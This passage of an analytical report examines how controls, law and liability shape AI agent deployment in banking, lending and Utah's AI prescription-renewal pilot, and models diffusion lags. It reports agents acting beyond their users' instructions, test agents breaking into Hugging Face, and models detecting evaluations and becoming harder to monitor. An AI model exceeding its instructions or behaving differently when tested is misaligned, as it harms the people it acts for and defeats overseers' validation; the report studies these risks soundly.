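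Banks often can't tell an agent from a person, or an agent that is following instructions from one that is not. Their security depends largely on recognising the customer, and experts at a June 2026 conference warned that banks had not designed their identity and fraud checks for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*).

A technical standard could supply the missing control. Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for secure logins, described to Daly a system in which an agent would carry a signed digital credential. The bank could then verify who had authorised the agent and for what, such as paying household bills of up to $200. Shikiar thinks banks are right to limit agents until such credentials exist. The alliance has an interest in this view because it would help write the standard, but the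 reasoning is sound.

Current rules also leave unclear who would bear the loss from an agent's mistaken transfer. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, a bank usually has to refund most of an unauthorised transfer from a consumer's account, but a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the login to whoever made it. The rule was written with people in mind and doesn't clearly cover an agent that goes beyond its instructions.

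Capability matters here too. According to Mills's sources, some agents seemed to take actions their users had not requested. A credential would show that a customer had authorised an agent to pay bills, but it wouldn't stop the agent from paying the wrong one. Banks may also have a commercial motive, since a customer who deals only with an assistant sees less of the bank's own products.

AI agents were accessing customers' accounts before banks restricted them, much as traders used unchecked access to exchanges before the SEC required brokers to check their orders. In both cases, the institution whose name or systems were at risk could not see enough of what others were doing through it. Trading continued under the SEC's rule, but some banks have shut the agents out. Those banks risk little by doing so because, for now, few customers are likely to change banks over it.

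### The European delay

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. Developers must manage risks, document the system, keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as many medical devices.

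The European Commission proposed the delay to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that would help firms comply were not ready. Immature controls therefore helped delay the law without stopping lenders from using high-risk systems in the meantime. Data protection law still limits fully automated credit decisions.

The Act gives firms a reason to deploy early. Its duties generally do not apply to a high-risk system already in use on the start date unless its design later changes significantly. A lender that installs a system in 2027 might avoid duties it would face if it waited until 2028. But the exemption may not help much with agents, because vendors change them so often.

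There is no good evidence yet on whether the delay changed deployment. Comparing two kinds of bank system could help show whether it did. The Act treats systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect financial fraud, and a bank might use similar technology for both. If the duties had been holding banks back, credit systems should now spread faster relative to fraud systems than before the delay. If banks had been waiting for finished standards to reassure them, the delay should have made no difference or slowed credit systems down. The comparison would need data from before November 2025, when firms first had reason to expect a delay.

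### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

In the United States, state and federal laws let only licensed professionals prescribe medicines. Utah can waive some state rules for companies that test AI under its supervision. In January 2026 it did so for Doctronic, a start-up whose chatbot renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The agreement runs for 12 months, according to Deseret News (2026).

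A patient confirms their identity online and answers questions about their medicines and medical history. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can send a renewal to a local pharmacy. If a request needs more attention, it passes the patient to a doctor at Doctronic's telehealth service. Renewals last 30, 60 or 90 days, and the system can't start a patient on a new drug. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports a $4 fee.

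Human sign-off is meant to decrease in steps. A physician must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the system can prescribe alone in that class, and physicians check a random sample of about 10%.

These reviews can catch common errors but not rare ones. If the system made a dangerous error once in 1,000 renewals, there would be a 78% chance that the first 250 contained none. Over the next 10,000 renewals it would make about ten such errors, and the 10% sample would include only one of them on average. To catch rare but serious drug interactions, the state would have to rely on other safeguards, such as rules that send patients on certain drug combinations to a doctor.

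The steps also affect the company's costs. If a physician costs $150 an hour and spends three minutes on a renewal, each review costs $7.50, almost twice the fee. Reviewing one renewal in ten would cost an average of 75 cents per renewal. On these illustrative figures, the service loses money until the state lets the physician review fewer renewals.

The move to full automation was taking longer than the January announcement might have suggested. In July, physicians were still reviewing every renewal, although Doctronic expected to automate fully soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The delay could reflect low demand, since each class needs 250 renewals, or problems that physicians found in their reviews.

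Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, reports early results that the state released. Physicians agreed with the system in 91% of cases at first and in 97% after a second review. Doctronic had claimed a 99% match with physicians' treatment plans, which is a different measure. Some of the remaining 3% may be cases in which the system was too cautious rather than wrong. If the physicians could see the system's recommendation before deciding, the 97% may be too high, because people tend to defer to a machine's answer. Yesil points out that agreement with physicians does not prove that patients avoid harm over time.

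### A dispute over who may approve it

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the state had signed it. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to halt the pilot because of side effects and drug interactions. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and the pilot continued. A five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the programme.

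Pharmacists have a more specific objection. One argument quoted in Drug Topics (2026) is that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but Doctronic can't. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the system should have access to patients' health records, and compares it with the information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. That comparison is fair, because many doctors also renew prescriptions without a new examination. But a doctor who knows the patient may notice something that the questions miss.

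Federal law is unsettled as well, and a state can't waive it. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission.

Under its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), Doctronic must still follow every federal, state and local law that the agreement does not expressly waive or modify. The company reportedly also carries malpractice insurance that covers the AI. If so, an insurer was willing to price the risk before it had much data on losses, perhaps because routine renewals are a fairly narrow task.

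Before Utah's waiver, Doctronic had a product it wanted to sell, but the law reserved prescribing for people. This is good evidence that a prohibition was holding back deployment. It doesn't show that the company lacked controls, since the waiver was a permissive rule and the state attached protective controls to it. Nor does it show that the system was ready to work alone, which the reviews are supposed to test. Utah has also made agreements with Legion Health, August AI and Nolla Health, so more results should follow.

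### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

An AI agent can't be sued or own property, so someone else has to pay for its mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. According to the American Banker article on SR 26-2, courts are placing liability on the organisation that deploys the AI.

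That organisation may recover little from its vendor. The same article reports that vendors' contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. If a bank paid $200,000 a year for an agent that caused a $5 million loss, the vendor would owe at most $200,000 and the bank would bear the other 96%. The maker of the autonomous eye exam is a rare exception.

If these reports are typical, the law is more settled for banks than people often suggest, and a bank that deploys an agent can expect to pay for most of the agent's errors. In that case, a more reliable agent or a higher cap would encourage adoption more than greater legal certainty would.

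A liability cap does not fully protect vendors either, because it binds the bank that signed the contract but not a customer or another company that the agent harms. This may be one reason developers warn investors of possible claims over agents' actions.

Insurance could cover some of the gap, but insurers have begun to exclude AI. Since January 2026, optional standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy terms for American insurers, has let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The change may matter less to banks than to hospitals or machinery makers, because general liability insurance mainly covers injuries, damaged property and harms such as libel in advertising. A bank whose agent pays the wrong person would usually claim under other policies.

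The American Banker article cites research by Gallagher Re and MIT that found lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Few companies used generative AI in 2021, so the number of lawsuits that year was probably very small. An insurer can learn little from the growth rate alone about how likely a particular agent is to lead to a claim.

A lawsuit in California may clarify what developers owe outsiders. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). OpenAI both built and ran the agents, so the case may not settle how a vendor and a bank should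 share a loss. But if a court finds that the break-in was foreseeable, other firms will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected an agent to exceed its instructions.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Missing or disputed control | What happened | Bearing on the controls claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banks' own agents | No federal standard for validating agents | Banks continued to deploy them | Against the strong form, at least for minor tasks |
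| Customers' agents at US banks | No reliable way to verify an agent or its authority | Banks blocked agents or limited them to reading | For the weak form, though some agents also misbehaved |
| High-risk systems in the EU | Duties postponed and standards unfinished | No measured change | None yet |
| Prescription renewal in Utah | Law reserved prescribing for people | Use began after a waiver, with physicians reviewing renewals | A prohibition delayed use, and human sign-off limits autonomy |
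| Insurance exclusions | Some losses may have no cover | No named deployment known to have stopped | None yet |

The most informative result is the split between reading customers' accounts and acting in them. A bank can tolerate an unidentified agent that looks at a balance, because the worst outcome is usually a loss of privacy, but it can't accept one that can send money. A missing control can therefore block one action but not another, even for the same agent.

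Counting such cases would not show how often controls matter. Mills relied on unnamed sources for much of the story about banks, and Morgan Stanley's spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. News stories cover conflicts between banks and agents and leave out agents that reconcile accounts without incident. Utah's pilot is visible because it needed a public waiver. Systems that firms dropped before launch rarely become public.

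Banks' records could fill part of this gap. A bank that included agents in its model inventory could also record which ones its validators rejected, and whether the reason was a high error rate, a missing test or an unacceptable legal risk. SR 26-2 doesn't call for banks to list agents, but supervisors could still request such records in examinations and publish the totals without naming any bank.

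## Forecasting the pace of agent deployment

One way to forecast the spread of AI agents is to add the lag from an older technology to the date when an agent becomes capable. In trading, medicine and lending, the lag to the 10% mark ranged from two to thirty years. Each technology's lag also depends heavily on which test counts as proof that the machine could do the job.

### Dates and lags side by side

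| Technology | Capability | Permission | Control | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic trading in US stocks | 1987 | 1997–2001; 2007 | 2011 for pre-trade limits | 2003–04 | 2008 |
| Clinical advice software | 1979 | 2009 | None | 2009 | 2012–13 |
| Autonomous eye screening | 2018 | 2018; payment from 2021 | 2018 | Not by 2023 | Not by 2023 |
| Mortgage underwriting | 1995 | 1995 | 1995 if the loan buyers' own limits count, otherwise 2013–14 | 1997 | 2000, or 2002 without a human credit review |

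Consumer credit scoring is missing because there is no reliable count of the share of decisions that lenders scored.

Most of the capability dates are debatable, so the next table gives the lags in years from both the dates above and reasonable alternatives.

| Technology | Capability date | Lag to 10% | Lag to 50% | Other possible date | Lag to 10% | Lag to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | 1987 | 16–17 | 21 | 1997 | 6–7 | 11 |
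| Clinical advice | 1979 | 30 | 33–34 | 2009 | 0 | 3–4 |
| Eye screening | 2018 | Over 5 | Over 5 | 2020 | Over 3 | Over 3 |
| Mortgages | 1995 | 2 | 5 | 1969 or earlier | 28 or more | 31 or more |

The 1997 date for trading is a guess at when programs could have handled many stocks rather than a few. The 2009 date for clinical advice is based on counting a program as capable only once it can read the patient's record by itself, which is fair because MYCIN needed so much typing. By the end of the 1960s, scoring predicted credit card defaults better than staff did, though nobody had shown the same for mortgages. The 2020 date for eye screening is when a second system received authorisation.

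Changing the dates used to measure the lag reverses the order. Mortgage underwriting has the shortest lag on the first set of dates and the longest on the second, while clinical advice goes from longest to shortest. A forecaster can therefore get either a short lag or a long one from the same history by choosing the dates.

The time use took to climb from 10% to 50% doesn't depend on the capability date, and it varied much less. It was four or five years in trading, three or four for electronic records, and about three for both mortgage underwriting and mammography software. We can therefore be more confident about how fast use will grow after it takes off than about when it will take off. But these cases include only technologies that did take off. Autonomous systems performed only about 0.1% of diabetic eye exams five years after the first authorisation, so a forecast made in 2018 from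 the other cases would have been badly wrong.

Lags also look shorter and steadier when measured from the permission date. Trading passed 10% two or three years after the switch to decimal prices, and mortgage software did so two years after Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released it. But the right rule is easy to choose in hindsight. A forecaster who counted from 1975, when Congress told the SEC to link the stock markets, would have waited 28 years for trading to pass 10%. The billing code for eye screening barely affected its use.

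### A gate or a yearly chance

The strong form of the controls claim implies that diffusion starts at the later of the capability date and the control date. The alternative is a hazard model, in which capability and controls each raise the chance that firms will automate a given decision in a given year. Akhavein, Frame and White used a hazard model to study small-business credit scoring.

Once an agent is capable, one formula covers both rules:

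s = 1 − (1 − r₀)^m (1 − r₁)^n

Here s is the share of decisions that firms have automated, m is the number of years without mature controls, and n is the number of years with them. The yearly chance that firms automate a remaining decision is r₀ before controls mature and r₁ afterwards. The gate rule is the case in which r₀ is zero, so the dispute is about how large r₀ is.

In trading, r₀ was far from zero. The climb from 10% to 50% took four or five years, which implies a yearly rate of 11% to 14%, and it happened entirely before binding pre-trade limits. Under the gate rule, the forecast date for reaching 10% would have been 2011 or later, at least seven years too late. In eye screening, where controls were in place from about 2018, r₁ was only about 0.02% a year.

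The hazard rule can fit all of these histories if the forecaster chooses the rates afterwards. That protects it from refutation but doesn't make it a good forecast. To test it on agents, a forecaster would have to publish the rates before the results are known.

### A loan and a prescription in 2027

Suppose an agent can process a loan application at the start of 2027, from collecting the documents to making the decision, as reliably as a good underwriter. Assume lenders automate 5% of the remaining decisions each year before controls mature, which is a guess, and 15% afterwards. At 15%, the automated share of decisions rises from 10% to 50% in 3.6 years, which is in line with the past.

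| Controls mature at the start of | Gate rule: 10% | Gate rule: 50% | Hazard rule: 10% | Hazard rule: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2029 | 2033 | 2029 | 2032 |
| 2031 | 2031 | 2035 | 2029 | 2034 |
| 2037 | 2037 | 2041 | 2029 | 2038 |
| Never | Never | Never | 2029 | 2040 |

The choice of rule makes little difference to the forecast if controls mature quickly. If they take until 2037, the two rules give dates for the 10% mark that are more than eight years apart, but dates for the 50% mark that are only about three years apart.

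The rules also give different estimates of how much better models speed up deployment. If controls mature in 2031, delaying the capable agent from 2027 to 2029 changes nothing under the gate rule. Under the hazard rule, the delay moves the 10% mark from 2029 to 2031 but pushes back the 50% mark by only about eight months.

All the hazard dates depend on the assumed 5% rate before controls mature. If controls mature in 2031, a rate of 1% would put the 10% mark in 2031, the same year as under the gate rule. A rate of 12%, as in trading, would put the 10% mark in late 2027 and the 50% mark in early 2032. Uncertainty about this rate matters at least as much as the choice between the rules.

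Prescription renewals are different because most states reserve prescribing for people. Without a waiver like Utah's, the automation rate is zero however capable the agent is. The gate rule therefore fits, but the gate is a legal prohibition rather than a lack of controls. Utah has about 1% of the US population, so automating every renewal there would still leave the national rate far below 10%.

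Suppose that from 2031, states with a fifth of the population let agents renew prescriptions on their own, and that renewals are spread evenly across the country. At the same 15% rate, agents would by 2035 handle half of the renewals in those states, or 10% nationally. The national share could not pass 20% until more states allowed it. If controls matured in 2031, the loan agent would reach 10% between 2029 and 2031, four to six years before the prescription agent, although both became capable at the same time.

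### What published forecasts predict

The best-known AI forecasts differ by decades, partly because they are about different events. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, forecasts when AI will be able to do AI research and then expert work in general. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute is about AI's effects on the economy and society.

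| Forecast by | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Experts in the survey | AI on sale outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
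| Superforecasters in the survey | The same | Median of 2047, on the same condition |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transformative economic and social effects | Over decades |

None of these forecasts gives a date when banks or hospitals will hand decisions to agents. Lifland and colleagues describe AI that can automate all white-collar work, which concerns capability rather than deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument applies even if progress in AI methods becomes arbitrarily fast. Someone could therefore accept 2027 as the date for capability and still expect diffusion to take decades. For example, adding trading's 16-year lag to 2027 gives 2043 for the 10% mark.

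Some of the disagreement about capability is real, however. AI that beat top experts at virtually all tasks would presumably meet the survey's standard of performance. The experts gave such a system an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, or about a 20% chance overall by 2039. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance of arrival before 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea of a sudden takeoff in AI abilities, so they disagree with the AI Futures Project about capability as well as deployment.

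Timing explains part of the gap. The survey ended in May 2026, before METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was running at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues relied most on that estimate. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration, but it would not have been surprised by an overall speed from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

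The median of 2050 assumes that the milestone arrives before 2100, so it is earlier than the date by which the experts thought the milestone more likely than not to have arrived. A rough interpolation from their answers puts that date in the late 2050s. The milestone's definition allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as human labour, so a system could meet it and still be far too expensive for a bank to use.

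The survey's milestone, AI beating professionals in every occupation, is much too demanding for a loan agent, because AI can become capable of a single task decades earlier. Software matched mortgage underwriters in 1995 though it could do nothing else, and Doctronic's agent was already renewing prescriptions under doctors' review in 2026.

The survey's forecast of social impact is closer to a forecast of diffusion. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, and another 35% that it would matter more. Their median date for AI outperforming professionals is 2050, ten years later, so many of them must expect less capable systems to spread widely.

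Forecasts of capability have also changed quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the authors' dates only slightly. Less than three months later, METR's estimate implied a speed-up that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance. But *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace predicted in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. In the loan example, a two-year error in the capability date moved the 50% mark by at most eight months, so a regulated sector may be less sensitive to these revisions than their size suggests.

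The August update also considered using AI companies' revenue to forecast when AI will automate coding. This method has the same weakness as Patel's inference from revenue, because missing controls can also keep customers away.

Conditional questions would better separate capability from adoption. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey that asked eight experts and ten superforecasters about AI's effects on society under several hypothetical scenarios. Eighteen people are too few for precise estimates, but the method would suit forecasts of deployment. For example, a panel could forecast when agents will approve 10% of US mortgages without human involvement, assuming that an agent passes a specified test in 2027.

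### Reasons to expect shorter lags

General-purpose models reduce the work of building each new application. Almost none of MYCIN's 500 medical rules would have helped a lender, whereas a bank can use one language model to read payslips, draft letters and check payments. If connecting the model securely to the bank's systems costs $1 million, using it for 20 tasks brings that cost down to $50,000 per task.

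Narayanan and Kapoor accept that general-purpose models have made some applications, such as translation, almost trivial to build. They doubt the same will happen where errors are serious, because much of an organisation's knowledge is not written down and privacy rules limit what it can share. Each sector, and sometimes each organisation, may have to learn from its own use of AI. A shared model would then reduce the work of building an agent more than the work of proving it safe for a particular hospital.

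Employees can also start using AI without anyone's approval, as some of Deloitte's interviewees discovered. A loan officer can open a chatbot in a browser, whereas a clinic had to buy a camera for autonomous eye screening. This should shorten the lag for advice much more than for decisions, because a loan officer can ask a chatbot about an applicant but can't authorize it to release the bank's money.

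AI may also make controls easier to build. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its Claude model proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Formal verification produces a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program has a certain property for every permitted input. Until recently, such proofs took experts years. AI could make it practical to prove that the software around an agent's model enforces an operating limit.

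These proofs apply only to 239 places where test programs feed data into the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes and in a modelled computing environment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Within those limits, they establish that a program won't crash or misuse memory, but not that it makes good decisions. They also concern ordinary code, not the behaviour of a language model.

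Even as proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove remains the harder job. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which an AI tool had to translate into formal mathematics the false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45. The tool added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. In another study the paper cites, the computer accepted 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements, but only 60.5% meant what they were supposed to mean.

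Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a reason to stress the need for experts, but the same problem could easily arise in a bank. Suppose a bank proves that its agent can't make a payment of more than $200 without approval. The proof could be correct and the agent could still send $1,500 to one account without approval, by making ten payments of $150.

In the simple inequality for when automation pays, making a control cheaper also helps less than making it catch more errors. The $2 control from the earlier example catches 95% of errors, which lets a firm tolerate an error rate of up to 3.2%. Cutting its cost to 20 cents raises that limit to only 3.9%. At the original $2, catching 99% of errors would raise the limit to 16%. AI would therefore shorten the lag most by finding errors that current checks miss.

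### Reasons to expect longer lags

By the same arithmetic, the highest tolerable error rate would fall from 3.2% to 0.8% if a control that had caught 95% of errors began to catch only 80%. This could happen even if the agent became more capable.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found signs of such a decline. Firms commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make this monitoring possible in new models before release. Many were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

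Models also increasingly notice that they may be in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in an AISI study, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites a figure of about 29% of transcripts for an earlier model. The tests were different, so the two figures do not measure a trend.

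Suppose a bank validates an agent that makes errors in 0.1% of the cases it classifies as likely tests and 1% of the rest. If the agent classifies 96% of validation cases but only 10% of real cases as likely tests, the bank will measure an error rate of about 0.14% in validation but see about 0.91% in deployment. If each decision saves $10 and each error loses $5,000, the agent would look profitable without controls in validation but lose about $36 per decision in deployment.

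A model may behave the same even when it detects a test, and a routine loan file probably looks less like a test than an alignment evaluation does. A bank could also make its tests harder to detect by replaying real applications through its normal systems, but this would lengthen validation. If validation took 18 months and the vendor released a new version every 12, the bank would always be using either an old model or an unvalidated one.

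The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that control should rely less on pre-release tests and more on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. If controls worked this way, they would expand alongside use, a pattern the gate rule can't describe. Deployment would probably start earlier but grow more slowly, as in Utah's pilot.

The problem is also legal. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. A hospital that can't reconstruct why its agent renewed a prescription will find it harder to defend the decision or recover the loss from the vendor. That could slow adoption even if the agent rarely made mistakes.

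### Indicators to watch

Better forecasts would need regular figures for each sector. Billing codes have no direct equivalent outside medicine, but loan buyers accepting loans that an agent approved could have a similar effect.

| Indicator | Trading | Lending | Health care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions without human sign-off | Share of volume that AI agents trade, apart from older algorithms | Share of all applications, including refusals, that no person reviews | Share of prescription renewals and eye exams that no clinician reviews |
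| Insurance terms | Cover for an agent's trading losses | Exclusions and price of cover for wrong decisions | Price of malpractice cover for each renewal or exam |
| Validation standards | Binding tests for agents as well as algorithms | Federal guidance that covers agents, which SR 26-2 does not | Number of systems with permission to decide alone, and for which conditions |
| Payment | Exchange fees and rebates | Loan buyers that accept an agent's approval | Billing codes and national rates for autonomous services |
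| Enforcement cases | Penalties for agents' faulty orders | Cases over agents' refusals or the reasons given for them | Malpractice judgments and licensing actions |

The share of decisions made without human sign-off is the only direct measure of diffusion, and nobody publishes it for agents. The UK survey comes closest, but it counts firms rather than decisions. A supervisor could ask each bank how many applications it decided that year and how many of those no person reviewed. If the share passed 10% before a binding validation standard existed, the gate rule would fail for agents as it did for trading algorithms. If a standard came first and the share still hadn't moved three years later, reliability, payment or slow redesign would better explain the slow pace.

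Insurance prices could be the earliest useful sign, because an insurer has to estimate expected losses. An insurer that charged 50 cents to cover each prescription renewal and paid $5,000 for each harmful error would have to expect at most one such error per 10,000 renewals to break even. A falling price would mean that the insurer expected smaller losses, but we couldn't tell from the price whether the agent or its controls had improved. A new exclusion is harder to interpret because the insurer may simply lack data.

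Progress on validation standards is easier to follow. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk. It aims to establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, not to impose requirements. It is written for AI developers rather than banks or hospitals, but it suggests that a control date of 2029 for the most capable agents would be early.

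Enforcement cases usually come late. The SEC brought its first case under the Market Access Rule in 2013, more than two years after the checks became binding and about five years after trading passed the 50% mark. A rise in cases could mean that agents are failing more often, that more firms are using them, or that regulators are looking harder. Dividing the number of cases by the number of automated decisions would help distinguish these explanations, but nobody publishes the number of decisions.
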